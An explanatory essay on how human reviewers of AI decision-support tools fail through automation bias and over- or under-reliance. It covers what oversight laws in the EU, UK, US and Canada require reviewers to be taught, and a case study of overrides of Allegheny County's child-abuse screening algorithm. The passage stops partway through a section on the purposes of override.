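# Training human reviewers of AI decision-support tools: limits, explanations and override

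## What a reviewer of AI recommendations does, and how review fails

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, a ranking or a recommendation to a person who makes the decision. Radiologists use such tools to read scans, airport screeners to search luggage, and judges to estimate the risk that a defendant poses. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and can accept, change or reject it, and an override is a reviewer's decision that departs from the recommendation. Organisations keep a reviewer in the process because someone must be accountable for the decision, because a person may know facts about the case that the software lacks, and because laws such as the EU's AI Act call for trained human oversight of high-risk systems. In experiments, reviewers often cannot tell a bad recommendation from a good one, although all of these reasons assume that they can, so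 the content of their training matters.

### From the tool's output to the decision

Hospital prescribing software is a convenient example because it involves few steps. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated version and gave it to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The student reads a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, then enters each one. If the software detects a likely error, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs, it shows an alert with a general warning followed by the details. The student can then remove the medicine, or give a reason for overriding the alert and prescribe it anyway.

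The student sees the history, the list and the alert, and can open a standard drug reference with one click. The instructions described the alerts as highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and asked participants to double-check them against the reference. They did not mention which kinds of error the software looks for. This matters because a prescription that raises no alert may be safe or may contain an error that the software does not check for. The student may change only the prescription, not the rule that triggers the alert, so the rule will produce the same mistake for the next patient.

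### Kinds of failure

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes both from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly and never check whether it is right in a given case. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, counting only cases in which a person first gave a different answer and then switched to the tool's wrong one. This excludes people who would have made the same mistake without the tool.

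Lyell and colleagues measured both failures. Each of their scenarios contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for the patient. In some scenarios the software flagged it, in some there was no software check, and in some the software missed it and flagged a safe medicine instead.

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, which in this study meant leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alert. Students did this in 64.3% of the scenarios with false alerts, but left out the corresponding safe medicine in only 7.4% of scenarios without software. An omission error is failing to act because the tool raised no alarm. Students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without software and in 77.8% of those where the software was running but did not flag it. Under-reliance was much rarer. Students overrode the alert and prescribed the unsafe medicine in 8.3% of scenarios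 with correct alerts. The balance between over-reliance and under-reliance may well differ elsewhere, because these were students using an unfamiliar system and the alerts they wrongly rejected concerned severe errors.

Automation bias and complacency can both cause review to fail. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A student shows automation bias by removing a medicine because of the alert, even after reading in the drug reference that it is safe. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A benefits officer with a long queue is complacent if they open the supporting documents in only one file out of fifty when the tool errs in one out of ten. This is true even on a day when all fifty recommendations happen to be right.

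*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes complacency as a shift of attention in which people with several tasks attend to the manual ones and leave the automated one alone. This shift is more likely when the system is highly reliable, and up to a point it is sensible. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, also links complacency to several tasks competing for the operator's attention.

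Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice, an effect researchers call "looking but not seeing". An instruction to check more often would help a complacent reviewer, but would do little for someone who has already read the contradicting evidence without taking it in.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether experience protects against over-reliance on AI. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for describing findings in breast images. Beside each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to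 trust the supposed system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

| Readers | Mean experience with mammograms | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, readers with more than ten years of practice were correct about twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but still less than half the time. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They had rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals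 About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Dratsch and colleagues suspect that this low confidence made them easier to mislead.

The size of the drop may not be the same in clinics. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the advice was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient depended on the readings. The radiologists also did not read the same images without suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

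*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison in a smaller study of a real product. Ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, a clear case of omission errors. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked as suspicious, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. So wrong prompts did not mislead these readers as wrong categories had misled the radiologists in the earlier study, although the readers still raised a concern about most of those healthy cases.

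None of this means that the tools do harm overall. Sánchez also reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. MASAI compared people who had a tool with people who had none, so it did not test whether the person improves on the tool. That can be worked out separately with a little arithmetic.

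### When review improves on the tool alone

Suppose the tool is right with probability p. The reviewer overrides a share H of its wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and a share F of its right ones (the false override rate). Assume also that an override always turns a wrong recommendation into a right decision, and a right recommendation into a wrong decision.

Right decisions then come from two places. The tool is right in a share p of cases, and the reviewer leaves 1 − F of those alone, which gives p(1 − F). The tool is wrong in a share 1 − p, and the reviewer repairs H of those, which gives (1 − p)H. Together:

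final accuracy = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)H

Without a reviewer, accuracy is p. Subtracting p from the line above leaves (1 − p)H − pF, so review raises accuracy only if

(1 − p)H > pF

Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the tool makes 100 wrong recommendations and the reviewer corrects 30 of them. If the reviewer also overrides 10% of the right recommendations, that spoils 90 good decisions, and accuracy falls from 90% to 84%. If the reviewer overrides only 2% of the right recommendations, that spoils 18, and accuracy rises to 91.2%. At this catch rate, the reviewer breaks even when overriding about 3.3% of the right recommendations.

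The condition becomes harder to meet as tools improve. H must be more than p/(1 − p) times F, which is about 2.3 times for a tool that is right 70% of the time, 9 times at 90%, and 99 times at 99%. A reviewer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad, and overrides at random, has H equal to F and can only help if the tool is wrong more than half the time. Simply telling reviewers to override more often is therefore poor training, since it may raise both rates together. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) draws a related distinction between losses from following a tool too much or too little and losses from failing to tell good recommendations from bad.

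This also means that an organisation learns little from counting overrides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it just as often. Final accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong recommendations and 33.3% if they override only right ones.

The assumption about what an override produces holds for yes-or-no decisions. With more than two options, a reviewer may reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so H should include only the overrides that end in the right answer. With H defined this way, the mammogram figures fit the formula. The suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 test images, and weighting the two accuracy columns in that proportion gives about 62% for the inexperienced readers, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the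 very experienced. Only the very experienced readers did better than the suggestions alone, and only slightly, even though the researchers had made the "tool" unusually bad. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that college admissions decisions have no single correct answer. The formula does not fit such decisions because there is no agreed p.

In studies where researchers can check the answers, people reviewing AI recommendations often do worse than the AI would alone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether statements were deceptive with help from a model that was about 90% accurate, but they were only 76% accurate. To score that low, they must have rejected around 15% of the model's right answers, or more if they also caught some of its errors. The same paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and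 colleagues, which found that combining people with AI tends to help where the people were already better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes frequent overrides and one study in which only some of the judges outperformed the algorithm.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* offers some reasons: people responsible for a decision want to contribute something to it, they underestimate how accurate the system is, and they prefer advice from a person. These are plausible, but they explain only why reviewers override correct recommendations. Reviewers also accept wrong ones. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, found that people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

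### When the two errors do not cost the same

Accuracy treats every wrong decision alike, and organisations seldom do. Let A be the harm that the reviewer prevents by catching a wrong recommendation, and B the harm that the reviewer causes by overturning a right one. Review is then worth having, leaving aside the reviewer's time, if

(1 − p)H × A > pF × B

With p = 0.9, H = 0.3 and F = 0.1, the left side is 0.03A and the right side is 0.09B, so review reduces harm when A is more than three times B. For example, if prescribing software passes medicines as safe, and letting through a dangerous medicine is five times as harmful as withholding a harmless one, the reviewer lowers accuracy from 90% to 84% but reduces harm from 0.50 to 0.44 units per case. If the two errors are equally harmful, the same reviewer increases harm.

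If a tool makes mistakes in both directions, this calculation has to be done separately for each kind of recommendation, because A and B swap places. Wrongly clearing a medicine harms different people from wrongly blocking it. Someone also has to choose the weights. A reviewer who hasn't been told which error the organisation considers worse will choose their own, and two reviewers may choose opposite ones.

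### What training might teach

Training can try to raise H, lower F, or both, and it might cover four subjects. The first is the tool's limits, meaning which facts about a case it never receives and which outcome it predicts, so that reviewers know where to look for errors. The second is the explanations that many tools attach to their recommendations, including what those explanations leave out. Dratsch, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), suggested teaching users about the system's reasoning process as a safeguard, though his experiment did not test this. The third is the purpose of override, that is, which kinds of disagreement the organisation wants reviewers to act on and what downsides it will accept. The fourth is how this tool, or an older one, has failed.

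Any of the four could backfire. A reviewer who has just heard about a disastrous failure may catch more errors but also reject more good advice, and when the tool is right nine times in ten, the harm from those rejections can easily outweigh the benefit of catching more errors. That is a good reason to follow *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) and record responses to right and wrong recommendations separately. A trainer can do this with practice cases whose answers are already known.

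## What the law requires reviewers to be taught

Several governments now require organisations to train the people who review AI recommendations. The EU's AI Act lists what those people must be able to do in more detail than the British, American or Canadian rules, but none of the four specifies a training course.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants and software in certain medical devices. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. A company that sells hiring software is a provider, and a bank that uses the software to sort job applications is a deployer.

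Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for people to decide on;
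- interpret its output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

The list covers a tool's limits, its explanations and override. It leaves out past failures, although a provider could describe those under limitations. It requires only awareness of automation bias, which is a weak requirement because doctors who had completed a course in AI still followed wrong advice in a randomised trial.

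Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. Training alone therefore doesn't satisfy the article. A trained recruiter who needs a manager's approval for every override has little authority, and the guide lists this arrangement among the ways oversight fails. It also warns that explanations may assume knowledge the overseer lacks, and recommends testing them with the people who will use them,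 though Article 14 doesn't require this.

A deployer can teach reviewers only the limits it knows about. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring software built on another company's general-purpose AI model. The software extracts information from CVs, scores each applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter chooses. If the model's developer withholds technical information, the software company may be unable to explain the model's weaknesses to the employer, who then can't explain them to the recruiter.

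### The 2026 amendments

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It weakened one training duty and postponed the others.

The weakened duty is Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual.

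An employer whose staff plainly misunderstood a tool could once have been accused of leaving them without sufficient AI literacy. That accusation is now much harder to sustain if the employer made some reasonable effort. The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are the burden on smaller companies and the variety of organisations that use AI. The Commission must now also publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

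The regulation left Article 14's list unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and migration, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, it is now 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Until December 2027, the softened Article 4 is the only one of these training duties in force.

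Two further provisions may narrow the duties. A grace period covers further units of a type and model already on the market by the relevant date, unless the design changes significantly. The Commission must also specify, by August 2027, where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way but not Article 26. A hospital might therefore have to train its radiologists under Article 26(2) even if the maker of their software no longer had to meet every item on Article 14's list.

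### The United Kingdom

In British data protection law, the quality of human review helps determine which rules apply. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes the new Article 22A of the UK GDPR in *Meaningful human involvement*. Under this article, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, the organisation must provide safeguards, including a way to contest it.

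The ICO's test is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. If reviewers haven't been trained to understand a tool well enough to disagree with it, their organisation may be making decisions that legally count as automated without realising it.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), guidance on automated decision-making, gives the example of a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by urgency. If the hospital triages on that basis without meaningful human involvement, the decision is automated. The guidance also warns that an organisation can misidentify the decision and so look for human involvement at the wrong point. For example, if hiring software rejects 900 of 1,000 applicants and a recruiter carefully reviews the other 100, training the recruiter does not add human involvement to the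 900 rejections.

The regulator's audit toolkit, ICO's *Human review*, tells organisations to give reviewers "adequate training" but does not describe it. It is more specific about working conditions. Reviewers should have appropriate qualifications, a manageable caseload, independence and influence over senior decisions. Organisations should also log each override with the reasons for it. One optional measure is "mystery shopping", in which the organisation uses deliberately misleading information to check that the human's input is meaningful. This is the British measure that comes closest to testing whether a reviewer notices a bad recommendation.

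Much of this is still provisional. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), published on 31 March, is a consultation draft that will feed into a statutory code of practice. The guidance was still not final in August, according to a law firm's commentary, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, so its wording on training will matter more than the draft's. The ICO has reason to be more specific, since its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

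### The United States and Canada

The American rules cover only federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that the people operating high-impact AI are adequately trained and assessed to interpret its output, act on it and manage the risks. Agencies had a year to document that they had implemented this and the memorandum's other minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use, with a written justification.

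Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from the Treasury Board, covers systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to support the officials who make them. A department first answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, from little effect on people to very severe and lasting effects. The training requirement rises with the level:

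- At level I there is none.
- At level II, the department must have documentation on the system's design and functionality.
- At level III, staff must also complete training courses.
- At level IV, the courses must recur, and the department needs a way to verify that staff have completed them.

The directive requires a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. It is the only one of these regimes that ties the amount of training to how much harm a decision could do. Even at level IV, however, it requires only proof of attendance.

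| Rule | Who needs training | In what | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 4 | Staff and others who operate AI for a provider or deployer | AI literacy, adapted to their background and the context of use | No set level of literacy |
| EU, Articles 14 and 26(2) | People who oversee high-risk systems | Limits, automation bias, interpretation, override and stopping, if the deployer follows Article 14's list | No set test or certificate |
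| UK, audit toolkit | Human reviewers | "Adequate training" | Log of overrides with reasons; mystery shopping is optional |
| US, M-25-21 | Operators of high-impact federal AI | Interpreting and acting on output, managing risks | Agency records of compliance; no common test |
| Canada, directive | Federal staff using systems at level III or IV | The system's design and functionality | At level IV, verified completion |

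### What the rules leave open

None of these texts sets a number of hours, prescribes exercises or gives a pass mark. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody explains who the overseer required by the AI Act should be or how to provide one. Her complaint is fair as far as training goes, but the vagueness has a reason, since the Act covers border control, hiring and medical devices, and a fixed ten-hour course would be too long for some tools and far too short for others. A rule could leave the hours open and still require each organisation to measure whether its reviewers catch errors.

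Without that measurement, an office can keep good records and still review badly. For example, a benefits office might have a tool that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a course certificate for every reviewer, and a log of 50 overrides, each with a reason. The office made 950 right decisions if every override corrected a wrong recommendation, but only 850 if every override overturned a right one. The certificates and the number of overrides would be the same either way. The written reasons might help an auditor tell which happened, but only if someone establishes what the right decisions were.

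The rules also don't specify when a reviewer should override. Article 14 gives the overseer the power to override "in any particular situation" and states that the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't specify how certain a reviewer should be before overriding, or which kind of error is worse, so reviewers must guess if their employer hasn't settled these questions.

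### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory tool

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, studied people in roughly this position. In its experiment, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with the help of AI recommendations (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). Some recommendations came from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

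The professionals were equally likely to follow the generic AI and the fair one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they worked with the generic AI. Working with the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still had an effect.

The researchers then held interviews and workshops with volunteers from the experiment, experts in fair AI and policymakers. Participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the interviews pointed to a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation, which is missing from Article 14. The professionals in the experiment could reject any recommendation, but nobody had told them that preventing discrimination was part of the job, or how much weight to give it against other aims.

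The study doesn't show that guidance would have solved the problem, because it varied the AI, not the reviewers' training. Discrimination is also hard to see one case at a time. A recruiter may find a recommendation to prefer one man over one woman reasonable, and the bias may become visible only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations. A reviewer would need figures from such comparisons as well as an instruction to be fair. The experts in the workshops wanted organisations to design the whole oversight system so that preventing discrimination does not depend on individual reviewers alone.

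## Child-abuse screening in Allegheny County: telling reviewers what override is for

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an algorithm that helps workers at a child-abuse hotline choose which reports to investigate. Supervisors can reject its recommendations, but some came to believe that managers wanted them to do so rarely.

### How the tool works

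When a teacher, relative or neighbour reports a concern about a child, a call screener takes the details and searches county records. The screener recommends either screening the report in, which means sending a caseworker to investigate, or screening it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, so the tool affects only decisions about the others.

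The tool calculates a score from 1 to 20 using more than 100 facts from county records, such as earlier reports about the family, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health treatment. If a report concerns several children, the screener and supervisor see the highest score among them. Investigators and courts do not see the score, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

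The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened the report out, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened it in. Version 2, which replaced it in November 2018, uses birth records, no longer uses public assistance records, and predicts only foster care. The score is therefore a forecast of a later decision by the authorities, and a child in immediate danger may have a low score.

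A foster-care score of 18 or more triggers a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a supervisor can still screen the report out after writing down the reasons, and the county prints the phrase in quotation marks to make this clear. Version 2 added a default of screening out low-scoring reports, which a supervisor can also override. These were the rules in 2021, and the county may have changed them since. Its more recent summary, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, still describes the tool as in use.

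The county created the default because, before the tool existed, staff had screened out one in four of the children whom the model would have put in the highest-risk group. Of the children in that group whose reports staff screened in, half entered foster care within two years. The county chose the threshold to include as many as possible of the children at raised risk of fatal or near-fatal injury.

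### What workers were told, and what they worked out

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of using it. They remembered training on how to run it and view the score, but few recalled being told which facts it used or how much each counted. The screen showed only the score or a message about the default.

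The county had published the model's documentation on the web, but it told its own staff little about the model because it feared they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted.

An earlier survey, in February 2017, had more favorable results for the training. All the screeners who answered said they were adequately prepared, and 94% said they understood what the score predicted and how it should inform decisions, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. But the survey relied on screeners' own judgment of how well they understood the tool and didn't test their understanding. By the time of the later interviews, the county had also changed the model, and five of the nine screeners had joined after the tool was introduced.

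Without detailed training, workers taught themselves. They guessed scores before running the tool and compared notes across their desks. Some ran it with and without a particular family member to see what changed. Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting beliefs with the model's documentation:

| What many workers believed | What the documentation showed |
|---|---|
| More earlier reports raise the score | Correct |
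| More contact with public services raises it | Partly correct: substance-abuse records raise it, but some mental health diagnoses lower it slightly, and welfare records no longer count |
| More people on the report raise it | Partly correct: more parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raise it, but more children lower it |
| Younger victims get higher scores | Largely correct |

These beliefs affected decisions, because workers discounted a high score when they attributed it to something they considered irrelevant. For example, a worker who believes that a family's many children inflated its score may discount the score even though the number of children actually lowered it.

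Keeping staff uninformed did not reliably prevent gaming either. One participant, who thought the type of allegation affected the score, was reluctant to enter too many allegations if they might raise it unfairly. A trainer could avoid teaching the weights and still explain which facts the model lacks, such as whether a father named on the report sees the child. In one case workers overrode a high score that seemed to come mainly from the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another they screened in a report with a low score because a relative missing from the tool's data was visiting the child.

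### Immediate safety and a two-year forecast

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners mostly wanted to know whether a child was safe now. They asked callers whether there was food in the fridge and whether the parents had drug or alcohol problems. The study shares most of its research team, and apparently its visits, with the first study, so its interviews do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

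A high score can be a good forecast and still be of little use. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report about a child who was already in custody. The family had a long history with public services and the tool gave a score of 20, but the screener wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would achieve nothing.

Workers also doubted that foster care was a good measure of abuse. They pointed out that some children enter care because of conflict with their parents, and that only the agency can remove a child, so its involvement makes removal more likely.

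The county had chosen the two-year forecast to make staff consider more than the immediate allegation. A deputy director complained in 2018 that screeners focused on the allegation and ignored the child's future risk, and said that getting them to trust the score was "a process". Some workers also objected to the forecast itself, telling Kawakami and colleagues that a long-term prediction had no place in a screening decision. Others were willing to consider it but did not know how to combine it with what the caller had told them. All four supervisors used the score when they were unsure, though workers generally ignored scores in the middle of the range.

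Staff need to know that the score predicts foster care within two years, but they also need to know what to do when a child seems safe today and the score is high.

### Pressure to agree

An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. Workers did not know whether there was an acceptable rate, but felt they had overridden too often in some months. Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement. One participant described screeners asking whether they had to assign a report that raised no safety concern, and worried that staff who declined might be accused of "not using the tool".

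Screeners seem to have felt the pressure even on reports that the default did not cover. One screener had said that the score never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then saw the same person switch from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score was below the mandatory threshold.

Having to explain overrides in writing also deterred workers from making them. The tool's designers wanted the explanations to make workers stop and think, and to collect feedback about scores that might be wrong. Workers found writing them tedious and seldom knew whether anyone used what they wrote. The replies they did get often explained why the score was right after all. Some workers stopped sending feedback, and workers believed they disagreed with the tool less often than they used to.

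The perceptions of these 13 people don't prove that the county set a limit or punished anyone. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that supervisors have "full discretion" and that staff document and review overrides. It points out that in the tool's first full year, supervisors screened in only 63% of reports with a mandatory score and about 30% of those with the lowest scores. Disagreement was therefore common early on, but these figures can't show how often supervisors would have disagreed if nobody had been counting, or whether staff felt equally free in 2021.

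### Overrides when the score was wrong

In the tool's first year and a half, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. To check whether workers could detect the bad scores, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and decided.

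Staff screened in 66% of all reports labeled mandatory, but only 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. They were somewhat more likely to override the label when it was wrong, though they still followed it in most of those cases.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among reports shown with a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the rest. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the screened-in families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Investigators could not see the score, so this is good evidence that staff had noticed something real. By contrast, the medical students described earlier missed many more dangerous prescriptions when their software failed to raise an alert.

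De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons. Workers could still look at the original records, where the missing information was correct, and they had learned to screen reports before the tool existed. The study was retrospective and could not test either explanation. Newer staff may not have experience screening without the tool, which is one reason a later experiment that trained novices on child-maltreatment cases is relevant.

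It also measured only one kind of mistake, a score that the model miscalculated. A correctly calculated score can still lead to a bad decision. Most overrides probably had nothing to do with miscalculated scores. Staff overrode 34 out of 100 reports that appeared as mandatory, including 43% of the wrongly flagged ones. About 40 of the 100 flags would have had to be wrong for those reports to make up even half of the overrides. That is unlikely, because most of the scores on screen were equal or very close to the correct ones. If override were only for catching miscalculations, most of these overrides would count as mistakes, but many of them may have been good decisions based on facts that the model did not have.

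### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions alone. They assumed that it would screen in every child with a score of 15 or more, and compared the result with what staff actually decided:

| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015 to mid-2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
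| Tool alone, hypothetical, 2016 to 2018 | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016 to 2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Staff did not follow a common plan to narrow the gap. Some said they never looked at a family's race, while five caseworkers said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported. One supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". Workers often disregarded high scores that seemed to come from a long history with public services, which Black families in the county were more likely to have.

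A smaller gap in screening rates may not be fairer, because if children in one group were at greater risk, equal rates could leave some of them unprotected. The study could not separate justified differences from unjustified ones. The size of the gap depends on the chosen threshold, but the tool alone produced a wider gap than staff did at every threshold from 10 to 20.

The tool alone was also somewhat more accurate, at 51.0% against 46.5%, when the researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child later entered foster care or was soon reported again. This comparison favours the tool because it was built to predict similar outcomes, while the workers were trying to judge something else. It is also imperfect because nobody knows what would have happened to a child if staff had decided the opposite.

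The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says in its recent summary that the tool cut the racial gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports from 10.6% to 1.8%, and that screeners treat it as extra information, not as a replacement for their judgement. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding about the tool alone, because the county is comparing its office with and without the tool. Staff who use a score selectively could end up with a smaller gap than either the office without the tool or the tool alone.

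It is harder to tell whether the tool caused the improvement. Cheng and colleagues, replying to an earlier version of the county's claim, noted that the county had introduced the tool for all screening decisions at once, while laws and office practices were also changing. The same objection applies to the newer figures if they come from a simple before-and-after comparison. A randomised trial of a similar score in Colorado avoids this problem.

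The writer Virginia Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform fear that an agency might one day let a tool like Allegheny County's decide alone, perhaps to save money. The county says it never intended the algorithm to replace human decisions.

A similar dispute concerns poverty. Many workers thought that families who relied on public services got higher scores. The county replied that, for 45% of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than that of similar families without benefits. One supervisor reasonably answered that families on benefits may be more likely to have other records that do raise the score, such as criminal records or public mental health treatment.

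### Four purposes of override

An agency may want reviewers to override a score for at least four reasons: to correct an error in it, to add facts the model lacks, to take account of law or fairness, and to report faults. This list, the example below and the conclusions about monitoring are the author's untested analysis, not county policy.

Suppose a father reports his former wife for leaving their nine-year-old alone every day after school. The parents are fighting over custody, and this is the sixth report in a year. Investigators found nothing after the first five. The tool's score is 19, so the default is to investigate. The file still lists the mother's brother, who has a criminal record, as living in the home, but he moved out last year. The school confirms that the child attends an after-school club until the mother arrives.

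If override is for correcting an error, the worker should remove the brother from the report and run the tool again. If the new score is below 18, the default no longer applies. If the score is still 19, it is now based on the right records, and the worker has no error to correct by overriding it.

If override is for adding facts, the after-school club matters even though the score of 19 may be correct. The worker must still know what the fact has to outweigh. The club is relevant to today's allegation, which is enough if the agency wants decisions about immediate safety, but it is little help in predicting the next two years. An agency that wants the forecast to count separately should ask for facts that bear on it, such as evidence that the five earlier reports were also part of the custody dispute.

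If override is for **applying law or fairness**, the worker can reject an accurate forecast. For example, if the law doesn't treat an hour alone at that age as neglect, the agency has no grounds to investigate, whatever the score. Fairness needs a more explicit rule, such as an instruction to ignore unfounded reports by a parent in a custody dispute. Otherwise some workers will adjust for biased reporting and others won't, and similar families will get different treatment.

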